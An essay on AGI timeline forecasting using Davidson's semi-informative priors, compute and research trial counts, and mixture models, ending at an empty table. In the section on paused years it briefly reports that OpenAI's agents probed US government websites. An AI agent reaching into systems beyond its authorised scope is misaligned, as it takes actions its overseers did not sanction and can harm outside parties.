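Davidson's corrected starting value of 1/300 gives a 20% chance of success within 75 years. A forecaster would get the same 20% by assuming that only 40% of such projects ever succeed and that half of those take less than 75 years. Davidson did not count the failures, so the 40% is only implied by his figure, but it is easier to argue about than 1/300.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
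|---|---|---|
| Feasible technology that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| Past developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

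The row about 2020 is a consistency check. Many fields are trying to build something that would change the world. If each were given high odds, the method would predict a new transformation every few years. An upper limit on the first-trial probability prevents that.

Davidson calls all of these arguments "fairly weak", because for each class either the relevance is unclear or the data are poor. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. The record of transformative developments is more relevant, but it may contain no case with an impact as large as AGI's. He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and thinks reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. Dividing his best guess by three lowers the forecast for 2027–2036 from 2.6% to 1.0%, and multiplying it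 by three raises the forecast to 5.6%.

Reviewers proposed other classes that Davidson did not work through, such as ancient ambitions like immortality and turning lead into gold. Another was the gap between the first idea of a technology and a working version, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson also suggests applying the method to whatever people in 1920 expected to be important and counting how often it would have been right. He did not do this, so the case for the method rests on its reasoning rather than a track record.

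The reference classes are also too broad to distinguish similar definitions of AGI. "Ambitious technology that a field is trying to build" describes both AI that matches an ordinary worker and AI that matches the top experts. A forecaster with a separate forecast for each definition therefore has to use their own judgment to set a lower first-trial probability for the harder one.

### Virtual successes and the start date

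These two inputs matter much less than the first-trial probability when that probability is low. If a forecaster starts at 1/100 and 100 years pass without success, the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/1,100 with a tenth of a virtual success, and only to 1/110 with ten.

Davidson finds both extremes unreasonable. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, a century would pass without success 37% of the time, so the failures are mildly surprising and should lower the estimate somewhat. The steep fall would suit someone who knew at the outset that AGI was either very easy or very hard, and the shallow one would suit someone with many closely similar projects to go on. The more alike the cases in a reference class are, the more virtual successes a forecaster should use, a link Davidson credits to two of his reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He prefers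 between a half and one virtual success. With a starting chance of 1/300 a year, going from a half to one raises his 2020 forecast of AGI by 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

For the start date, he tries 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, and 1650, when philosophers were starting to represent reasoning with symbols. With 1/300, the 2000 start gives a 4.8% chance by 2036 and the 1650 start gives 2.3%. He also tries 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work, and gets 0.2%.

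That last figure comes from counting a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the 2010s. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast returns to about 3%. Counting from an earlier date is equivalent to starting in 1956 with lower odds. Someone who began at 1/300 and has seen 139 failures is in the same position as someone who begins at 1/439.

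### What seventy failures can teach

The table uses one virtual success and a 1956 start. It compares the chance of AGI in the first ten years, as a forecaster would have judged it in 1956, with the chance in the ten years from 2027.

| First-trial probability | First ten years, judged in 1956 | 2027–2036, after 70 failures | Reduction due to the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12% | 86% |
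| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% | 54% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 39% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 18% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 6% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.33% | 0.32% | 2% |

The lower the first-trial probability, the less we learn from each failure. If someone in 1956 gave AGI an even chance of arriving within a year, seventy years without it should have greatly lowered their yearly odds. The same seventy years should barely change the odds of someone who expected to wait three thousand years.

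So a forecaster cannot reach a very low probability from the failures alone. Suppose a sceptic in late 2026 gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 because of seventy years of failure. To reach 1% with this formula, the sceptic must have started at about 1/920, which means giving even odds in 1956 that AGI would take more than nine centuries. That view may be defensible, but it needs an argument about how hard AGI is, and the failures are only a very small part of that argument.

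Seventy failures count strongly against confidence that AGI is close. Under this formula, with one virtual success and a 1956 start, the chance of AGI arriving in 2027–2036 cannot exceed 12.5%, however high the first-trial probability. To justify a 50% chance, a forecaster needs a much later start date or another kind of evidence.

### Research does not come in equal tries

Like Laplace's rule, Davidson's formula wrongly treats years of research as exchangeable. It makes 1957 the likeliest single year for AGI to arrive, although nobody could have built it then.

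Davidson replies that if AGI had no chance of arriving in the first ten years, the forecaster can start counting later, say in 1966. He concedes that this is crude, because the chance would not jump from zero overnight. He also argues that the forecast depends mainly on how hard AGI looked at the start and how much one should learn from the failures. He thinks a different curve that kept those two judgments would change the result for 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits that this argument is not conclusive.

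His best reply is a conjunctive model, which removes the fault. In this model, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability, and arrives when all are complete. Two achievements that each start at 1/100 a year each have a 50% chance of being finished within 100 years. The chance that both are finished by then is 25%, the same as for a single project that starts at 1/300. But the chance of finishing both in the first year is only 1 in 10,000.

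By the end of 2020, the chance that both parts were finished was 15.4%, and by the end of 2036 it is 20.0%. Deleting the past and rescaling gives

(20.0 − 15.4) / (100 − 15.4) ≈ 5.4%

for AGI by 2036, against 4.2% in the simple model. From the end of 2026 the figure is 3.4%, against 2.6%. The more realistic model gives a higher forecast because the total for the first century is fixed at 25%, and whatever probability it removes from the 1950s and 1960s has to go to later years.

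Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which the steps must be completed one after another, at most one per year. With ten steps, the yearly chance is lower than in the simple model for about fifty years and then overtakes it. After that, the two stay within a factor of two of each other.

### Steps already completed

Both models leave out how many parts people have already finished, and the forecast is very sensitive to that number. In the two-part example, after 70 years without AGI, there is a 59% chance that one part is done and a 41% chance that neither is.

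| State of the two parts at the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|
| One finished, one open | 5.6% |
| Both open | 0.3% |
| Unknown | 3.4% |

A forecaster who knew that both parts were still open would have to cut the forecast to less than a tenth. Davidson deliberately leaves out such knowledge because judging what remains requires studying the details of AI, and he wanted a starting point that anyone could compute before doing that. He shows how strong the effect can be by giving each part Laplace's generous odds. With three independent parts unsolved from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been below 1%, but the chance by 2120 would still have been 22%.

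Critics of short forecasts often argue this way, listing things that AI cannot yet do and multiplying their probabilities. This is valid only if the parts are independent. To show how extreme that assumption is, Davidson supposes that AGI has a thousand parts and people have finished 997 of them. The model would still count each of the last three as a separate seventy-year failure, and the 997 successes would not raise the odds of finishing the rest. If one improvement in training could supply several missing abilities at once, multiplying gives a number that is far too low.

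### The arbitrary first trial, and the missing evidence

Under a copy of Epoch AI's guide on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that the method was useless because AGI research had no clear-cut first trial, so the first trial could not have a sensible probability or be informative about every later one. The point about 1957 is fair, since nobody has a considered opinion about that year in particular. But the forecaster can derive the 1/300 from a 25% chance of success within 100 years, and any other unit of time would work as well. People can disagree sensibly about the 25%.

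The complaint that the method ignores progress is harder to answer. Davidson agrees that for some people progress is the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought that ignoring it made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were then far from AGI. His remedy was to let the forecaster assume no AGI before some later year and rescale the probabilities. He also advises against the method when progress can be measured directly, as it could for the number of transistors on a chip.

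The formula also doesn't suit a forecaster who is confident of a latest date. It has a long tail, so fitting it to put most of the probability before a deadline makes an early arrival too likely. For example, if someone is 90% sure that an invention will arrive within 74 years and fits the formula to that belief with one virtual success, the result is a 50% chance that it arrives within about eight years.

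### Two complaints from the reviewers

The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), written before the report was published, begins by contrasting two kinds of paper. In an ideal mathematical paper, the introduction states the assumptions and conclusions, so a reader who trusts the calculations can stop there. In others, the reader has to search the text for the key assumptions. The published report states its four inputs in the opening summary. Anyone who copies the method should do the same, since a stranger can reproduce the 2.6% from "1/300, one virtual success, 1956, calendar years".

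Joe Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the full report, thought it was the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but he would not bet on its conclusions. He doubted that anyone could list every relevant factor. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, forecasters have to reset the inputs after each one.

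Halpern mainly objected to giving a single probability at all. A coin known to be fair and a coin we know nothing about both get 50%, though a sensible person might act differently with each. He would keep a set of weighted forecasts and choose the action that limits regret if a less favoured one turns out to be right.

Davidson answered with a simple example. Four of five equally weighted forecasts say that AGI is far off, and one says that it is near. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises average value does not invest. But not investing risks a regret (the shortfall from the better choice) of 2, compared with 1 for investing, so Halpern's rule favours investing. Davidson agrees that averaging the forecasts is harmless only for people who maximise average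 value. A forecaster who doesn't know how others will use the number should therefore report the range as well. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, Davidson's preferred first-trial probabilities of 1/1,000 to 1/100 give a 0.9% to 5.6% chance that it arrives by 2036.

### The 8% forecast, seen from 2026

In 2021, Davidson put the overall probability of AGI by the end of 2036 at 8%, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%. This is higher than the calendar-year result mainly because he also averaged in versions that count growth in researchers or computing power, even though he gave some weight to AGI being impossible. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

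That 4.6% is the figure to compare with forecasts made in 2026, and it is far below the best-known ones. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 76% chance that a higher bar than Davidson's will be met by January 2037. The Metaculus median for the harder question is in the early 2030s, also well before 2036.

By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who starts from Davidson's odds of 1 to 21 needs evidence about 66 times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 as if it doesn't to reach odds of more than 3 to 1. Six independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely in the first case, would be nearly enough. Progress in AI since 2020, which Davidson's method leaves out by design, might supply them. The dispute is then over how many of the pieces are independent. Six high scores on similar tests come mostly from the same improvement in the same models, so a forecaster who counts each as a separate doubling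 of the odds will be much too confident.

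## Choose what to count: years, researchers or computing power

Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 combines three ways of counting trials. As of 2020, his central estimate was 4% if each calendar year is a trial, 8% if the trials are increases in the amount of research done, and 15% if they are increases in the computing power used to train AI systems. The estimates differ, despite the same record of failure, because AI research and computing power had been growing unusually fast and he expected the growth to continue.

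### How growth sets the hazard

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much of some input AGI needs, and thinks the chance that it needs more than C units falls as a power a of C. This is the Pareto distribution again, with an input in place of time. If the input starts at C₀ and grows at a rate g, it is e^(gt) times as large after t years, so

P(no AGI by t) = (C₀/C)^a = e^(−agt)

The hazard is therefore constant at a × g per year. It halves if growth halves and falls to zero if growth stops.

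With a = 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power has an 11% chance of being enough. If computing power grows fivefold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61, and the yearly hazard is 8%. If g is half that, computing power grows about 2.2-fold a year and the hazard is 4%.

The hazard rises over time if the forecaster sets a maximum, M, on the number of operations AGI could need. Suppose belief is spread evenly over orders of magnitude up to M, so that AGI is as likely to need between 10^30 and 10^31 operations as between 10^35 and 10^36. The yearly hazard is then g divided by ln(M/C). As C approaches M, the same growth uses up a larger share of the remaining range. The table sets M at 10^41 operations and starts C at 5 × 10^26.

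| Belief | Hazard now | Hazard after ten more years without AGI | Hazard now if growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto in calendar years, exponent 1, after 70 years | 1.4% | 1.25% | 1.4% |
| Pareto in computing power, a = 0.05, fivefold growth a year | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Even over orders of magnitude up to 10^41, fivefold growth a year | 4.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% |

Someone who sets a ceiling on what AGI could need should explain why it could not need more, since the rising hazard comes entirely from the ceiling.

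### Counting research

Davidson's unit of research is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He takes it from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology of level A improves at a rate proportional to the number of researchers times A^φ. If φ is below 1, A grows as a fixed power of all the research done so far, so each 1% rise in total research raises A by the same percentage. Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI.

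This last step is the debatable one. He notes that a forecaster could instead give equal chances to equal absolute increases, which would make recent years count for far more than early ones. He prefers percentage increases because people are unsure of even the order of magnitude of the research required.

To convert his 1/300 a year into this unit, he assumes that the figure applies to research growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. At that rate a year contains about 4.2 trials, which puts the first-trial probability at about 1/1,270. But AI was growing faster than research in general, with peer-reviewed AI papers increasing by 11.4% a year over two decades. Growth of 11% gives about 10.5 trials a year, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 7.9%.

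The result depends on a growth rate that nobody has measured well. Davidson's sources suggest anything from 3% to 21% a year, which gives results from 3.2% to 11%. Fields also grow at very different speeds, and if he had taken 8.6% as the normal growth rate, his result would have been 5.1% instead of 7.9%.

### Counting computing power

For computing power, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount used to train a single AI system. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computing power used in AI research, but that total is harder to measure and forecast.

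He starts the count with the amount of computing one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 10^11. The largest known training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million and used roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. Together, the lower price and higher spending increased the amount of computing bought by a factor of 4.6 × 10^17, or about 4,090 successive increases of 1%.

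The first-trial probability again comes from the 1/300 figure. Davidson judges that doubling all the research done so far is equivalent to about five doublings of computing power, partly because better methods had doubled the efficiency of image-recognition training 5.5 times in seven years. This implies a first-trial probability of about 1/6,300. The chance by 2036 is then 7% if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

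These are below his 15% because he raised his central estimate, mostly by moving the start date, after considering some biological comparisons. In one, developers would need to run an AGI for at least two weeks to debug it. If the AGI uses as much computing power as a human brain, that takes about 10^21 operations, so failures with less computation than that are uninformative. He combines this start with an even chance of AGI by 10^41 operations, a rough estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution. This gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 22% with the higher. He doesn't literally believe these comparisons, and a reader who rejects them should use about 10% instead of 15%.

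Another of them gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run used as much computation as a brain does in 30 years, about 10^24 operations. It already looks poor, because the largest run has now used about 500 times that much.

### Bringing the count up to date

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 used, which adds 745 failed trials and brings the total to about 4,835. Davidson's lower spending path would have reached 6.5 × 10^26 operations by 2036, so nearly all the trials expected on that path by 2036 had already failed by 2025.

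A forecaster who counts computing power therefore has to rule out the amounts that have already failed to produce AGI, whatever the date. With a first-trial probability of 1/6,300, AGI had a 6.7% chance of arriving between the amount used for GPT-3 and the amount used for Grok 4. It didn't, so the chance per trial fell by about 7%. The forecast depends much more on how many trials the next decade will contain than on this update.

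The table gives the chance of AGI in 2027–2036 if 2026 ends without it. In the slower case, computing power triples each year through 2028 and then grows by 50% a year, while AI research grows by 11% a year and then by 4.3%. In the faster case, the early rates continue.

| What counts as a trial | Growth slows after 2028 | Growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year, from 1956 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
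| 1% more research, from 1956 | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest run, from 1956 | 4.7% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only from 10^21 operations | 8.4% | 15.7% |

Errors in the estimates of past training runs matter little here. Epoch AI marks many of its figures as speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. An error of a factor of four adds or removes only 139 trials out of thousands.

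Using the largest training run as the unit is a more serious problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there points out that "most" means the strongest models may have used more. Still, if no run has exceeded Grok 4's, Davidson's count includes no trials since 2025, although AI systems have improved a great deal in that time.

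Size has also been a poor guide to a model's ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5, perhaps because it lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Counting only pretraining, the first stage of training, would do no better. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same prediction error after pretraining, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for correct answers.

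Total computing power would be a better unit, and it has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Only about half of it went to research and training in 2025, a smaller share than the year before, so the part that might produce AGI grew more slowly than the whole. The growth rate also depends on the measure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's figures, says that the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6 times in a year by peak operations, and 4.6 times by the number of AI agents they could serve. If each 1% increase counts as one trial, that year adds 96 trials by the first measure and 153 by the second.

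A forecaster who switches units has to recount past trials in the new unit and derive a new first-trial probability. Adding this year's 153 trials to a total counted in operations would give a meaningless number.

### If growth slows around 2030

The case for expecting AGI either soon or much later depends on this link between growth and hazard. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (March 2025, updated October 2026), argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while computing power and research staff are growing fastest. The writer thinks both can keep growing at recent rates until at least 2028, but not much beyond 2030.

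Computing power available for AI has been tripling each year, partly because AI has taken over factory capacity that used to make chips for phones. AI chips now use about half of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Once AI chips fill those lines, growth would depend on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to the article, world chip production might then grow by as little as 20% a year from 2029. At that rate, with chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year.

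Under the constant-hazard formula, the yearly hazard falls by 63% if yearly growth in computing power slows from threefold to 1.5-fold. Growth in staff is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and a field can grow tenfold only a few times before it runs out of qualified people.

Epoch AI also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Longer training times account for about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018, and if they stop increasing, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. There is little sign of a slowdown in chip sales so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. 80,000 Hours also concedes that enough revenue could overcome some of the limits, since electricity is a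 small part of the cost of running AI and companies could pay two or three times as much for it.

The article gives rough odds of 40% that transformative AI arrives before growth slows, 30% that it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If the first period is 2027–2029, 40% works out to about 16% a year. If those years pass without it, the 30% for 2030–2035 rises to 50% (30 of the remaining 60 points), or about 11% a year.

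The argument seems to call for a larger drop than that. A 63% cut in the hazard would leave about 6% a year, or a 31% chance over the six years. The writer expects growth to slow gradually and thinks AI may be close to the goal by then, which could explain the difference. He also warns that his odds can move by 25 points from day to day. But anyone who says the yearly chance "decreases substantially" after about 2030 should check that it does so in their own forecast.

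### If AI does the research

Growth in research need not slow if AI systems can make up for the shortage of new researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, this depends on whether AI can contribute enough to its own development before the bottlenecks slow progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, also says that AI's growing contribution to its own development is changing the pace of progress.

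We can use the researcher count to estimate how much this might matter. If 2027 adds 11% to all past AI research, the year contains 10.5 trials, and the chance of AGI that year is about 0.5%. If AI doubled every researcher's output, the year would add 22%, or 20 trials, and the chance would be about 1%. If AI multiplied output by twenty, the year would contain 117 trials, and the chance would be 5.5%.

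Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that AI tools have already made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and that on the current trend the gain will reach twentyfold in 2028. The group thinks this would noticeably speed up AI progress. But the twentyfold figure is only for programming. If programming is half of a researcher's work, even infinitely fast programming only doubles the output, because the other half takes as long as before. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of research AI can do, and how soon the remaining work limits the pace.

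Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs and how they allocate computing power. With these figures, a forecaster could count AI's work as researcher-years instead of guessing. Even without them, a forecaster can learn something from the passing years. If AI were about to take over research, growth should speed up, so several more years of ordinary growth would make that less likely and a slow 2030s more likely.

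### A paused year is not a full failure

Davidson's calendar trial is a year of sustained research, so a year in which people deliberately hold back research counts for less. Counting researchers or computing power instead makes this adjustment automatically, because a year without growth in the chosen input adds no trials.

The pauses so far have been partial. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The commenter on backslashN's post says Anthropic has put off a large pretraining run until January 2027. Much of the work at both companies continued, as did work at other developers.

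Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast hypothesis, with a 30% chance of AGI in each normal year, and a slow one, with a 3% chance. After a normal year without AGI, the probability of the fast hypothesis falls from 50% to 42%. If the pauses removed half of the year's opportunities, it falls only to 46%. If they removed all the opportunities, it stays at 50%.

How far a pause lowers the chance of AGI by a fixed date depends on what happens afterwards. Chip factories keep running while a company holds back a training run, so the company may later start a much larger run than it would have a year earlier. In that case the pause has postponed trials without removing them, and moving every date back by a year would overstate the delay. A pause can also be evidence that AGI is near, if the developers stopped because their systems had become too capable to control.

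80,000 Hours gives its odds "absent a major pause", so they are conditional forecasts. Turning the 40% into an unconditional forecast requires estimates of how likely a major pause is and how likely the event would be if one happened. If a major pause has a 25% chance and would cut the 40% to 10%, the overall chance is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or 32.5%. The forecaster should define a major pause in advance, as well as the event, so that it is clear later whether the delays of 2026 counted as a pause.

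## Divide belief among easy, hard and impossible

People waiting for an invention often don't know whether it is nearly within reach, very hard or impossible. A mixture forecast averages the forecasts under these hypotheses, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is. The weights change as years pass without the event, and the example of searching for a lost letter shows how, using only fractions.

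### A letter that may not be in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe an assistant who puts 80% of letters in a desk and the rest somewhere else. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. As someone opens the drawers one by one without finding the letter, how likely is it to be in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

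Each drawer starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* treats the 20% chance that the letter is not in the desk as two imaginary drawers that nobody can open, which makes ten equally likely places. After the searcher finds i drawers empty, 10 − i places remain, and the searcher can open 8 − i of them. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − i).

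| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The chance for the desk falls while the chance for the next drawer rises, as with a fixed deadline and a ten-year window. Suppose each drawer stands for a decade, and someone in 1956 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the eight decades from 1957 to 2036, with 20% left for later or never. If 2026 ends without AGI, that person should raise the chance for the last decade from 10% to 33%, which is consistent with the original forecast.

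The 20% chance that the object is outside the desk keeps the searcher from becoming certain. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes deduces that a pearl is inside one of six plaster busts. Each time a bust breaks and turns out to be empty, he grows more confident about the next, until he is certain of the last. Someone who gave his theory only a 50% chance would start with a probability of 1/12 for each bust, and would give the last one only 1/7 after the other five turned out to be empty.

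A strong initial belief can survive a long search. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, calculates that a searcher who starts out 99% sure an object is there, and searches 99% of the places without finding it, still has an even chance of finding it in the last 1%. The chance that the object is there is also even after searching everywhere, if the searcher overlooks it 1% of the time. In research, overlooking the object would mean abandoning an approach that would have worked with better tools.

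### What people answer

Falk and colleagues tested 36 undergraduates and 25 students in their last year of high school, all in Massachusetts. Each student answered one question about the desk and one about a bus stop. In the bus problem, a tourist starts waiting at 11:30 p.m. for a bus that runs every half hour, but only 60% of the city's routes still operate at that time. If the bus is running, it is equally likely to come in any five-minute slot before midnight. Each student was asked about the whole search or wait in one problem and about the next drawer or slot in the other. They had to give numbers for one problem, and for the other say only whether the chance had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

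Of the 61 students, 35 gave a falling chance for the whole search and 27 a rising chance for the next step, but only 12 gave both. Nobody got all three numbers right on any numerical question. On 81 of the 122 forms, the answers kept one of the starting probabilities fixed:

- On 43 forms, the student kept the total fixed. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!"
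- On 38 forms, the student kept the chance for each drawer at 10%. The chance for the desk then falls to 70%, 40% and 10%, instead of 78%, 67% and 33%.

The forecasters who said 60% or 30% instead of 43% for an event by 2040 were making the same two mistakes.

Falk and colleagues think the students treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what the searcher knew. The students had all taken some introductory statistics, and several were trying to avoid the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. A run of tails doesn't change the odds for a coin known to be fair. But the searcher doesn't know whether the letter is in the desk, so each empty drawer is evidence that it isn't.

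Drawing the missing places helped. The researchers gave 54 other students a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and 18 answered correctly. In a larger group of 109, 48 gave the right chance for the unlocked drawers and 73 for the next drawer. All 163 students then tried the bus problem, and none solved it. Students could see that the other 20% was in the locked drawers, but nothing in the bus story shows where the other 40% is. Falk and colleagues suggest a version in which the bus is certain to come by 12:20, in one of ten equally likely slots, and the tourist gives up at midnight. Forecasters can do the same by listing the outcomes beyond their deadline as places they will not get to search.

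Teigen and Keren (2006), in *Waiting for the bus*, found similar errors in 16 versions of a simpler problem. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. This rules out the other 80% of days and leaves two equally likely cases, so he has a 50% chance of catching the bus. Most people said 10% or 90%.

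Experienced searchers may do better without calculating. Fanshawe reanalysed two studies in which 22 radiologists looked for lesions on chest X-rays after being told that 30%, 50% or 73% of the images contained one. On images without lesions, they looked for an average of 8 to 10 seconds when told 30% and 17 to 18 seconds when told 73%. Fanshawe shows that these times are consistent with stopping once the chance of a lesion falls just below 20%. However, his model assumes that the radiologists update correctly, so it can't show that they do. The second study also fits less well, since its times imply that radiologists who were told 73% kept looking until the chance was about 9%.

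### Three hypotheses and seventy failures

Finding a drawer empty rules out that drawer for good. Some research failures work the same way, but often a failed year leaves the next year's chance of success much the same, assuming success is possible. Falk and colleagues describe this kind of search too, with an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has already opened. After seven failed tries, the chance that her letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 61%, and the chance that her next try finds it has fallen from 10% to 7.6%. Both chances fall in any search where success may be impossible and, if it is possible, every try has the same chance of succeeding.

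Now let each try be a year, and suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to three hypotheses about AGI: it is easy and has a 5% chance of arriving each year, it is hard and has a 0.5% chance, or it is impossible. Imagine 3,000 worlds, 1,000 of each kind. After 70 years, AGI has still not arrived in about 28 of the easy worlds, 704 of the hard ones and all 1,000 of the impossible ones. Each hypothesis's new weight is its share of these 1,732 worlds.

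| Failed years | Easy (5% a year) | Hard (0.5% a year) | Never | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 23% | 37% | 39% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 10% | 41% | 48% | 0.7% |
| 70 | 1.6% | 41% | 58% | 0.3% |
| 200 | almost 0 | 27% | 73% | 0.1% |

The hard hypothesis has the same weight after 70 years as after 30, because it gained as much from the easy hypothesis as it lost to the impossible one. Its weight starts to fall only after the easy hypothesis has almost no weight left.

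From the 36th failure on, "never" has more than half the probability, so the forecast has no median date. A forecaster who still gives a median year is ignoring the possibility of "never".

### How much the starting weights matter

The table shows the results after 70 failures for different starting points.

| Starting point | Easy | Hard | Never | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as above | 1.6% | 41% | 58% | 2.6% |
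| "Never" at 10%, the others at 45% each | 2.9% | 74% | 23% | 4.8% |
| Easy at 80%, the others at 10% each | 11% | 37% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Equal weights, but easy means 2% a year | 12% | 36% | 51% | 4.1% |
| Equal weights, but hard means 0.05% a year | 1.4% | 48% | 50% | 0.8% |

The forecast for the next decade varies by a factor of eight, and the weight on "never" ranges from 23% to 58%. After seventy years of failure, it is fairly clear that AGI was not easy, in the sense of having a 5% chance each year. Those failures divide the odds of the easy hypothesis against "never" by 36. A forecaster would have had to start with 97% on the easy hypothesis for it to still have half the weight, with the rest split equally.

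The failures are much weaker evidence about whether AGI is hard or impossible. They divide the odds on 0.5% a year against "never" by only 1.4, and barely change the odds on 0.05% a year. In a 2012 paper on AI forecasting, Muehlhauser and Salamon reached a similar result by treating each year as the toss of a coin with unknown bias. A coin that gives AI in 10% of years would produce 56 failures in a row only 0.3% of the time. But the same failures barely change the odds between a wait of 200 years and a wait of two million. A forecaster who ends up at 58% for "never" assigned most of that probability at the start, and has to defend it with an argument about AGI itself.

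### Davidson's mixtures

Davidson used the same method to combine different first-trial probabilities. He gave equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 in 1956, with one virtual success each, and found that by 2020 the weights had become 7%, 36% and 56%. A fixed 10% chance each year would have kept only 0.1% of the weight. The 1/10 hypothesis kept more because, like the other two, it includes a range of possible yearly chances, some low enough to make 64 failures unsurprising.

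Updating the weights lowers his forecast of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. When the mixture contains only 1/100 and 1/1,000, it lowers the forecast from 5.2% to 4.4%. So updating the weights matters mainly when the mixture includes a hypothesis under which AGI would probably have arrived already.

Davidson first thought this step was optional, but an example changed his mind. Alex thinks a red button is equally likely to be broken or to make a sound on half of all presses, and he refuses to change these weights. He therefore gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, which adds up to a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But he also gives a 50% chance that the button is broken, which leaves at most a 50% chance of any sound, so his probabilities contradict each other. Someone could offer him a set of bets that are each fair by his own probabilities but together guarantee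 that he loses money. After each silent press, he should have moved weight towards the button being broken.

Davidson also tried a 20% starting weight on AGI being impossible, with a single first-trial probability for the other 80%.

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 | AGI by 2036, ignoring "impossible" | AGI by 2036, with "impossible" in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
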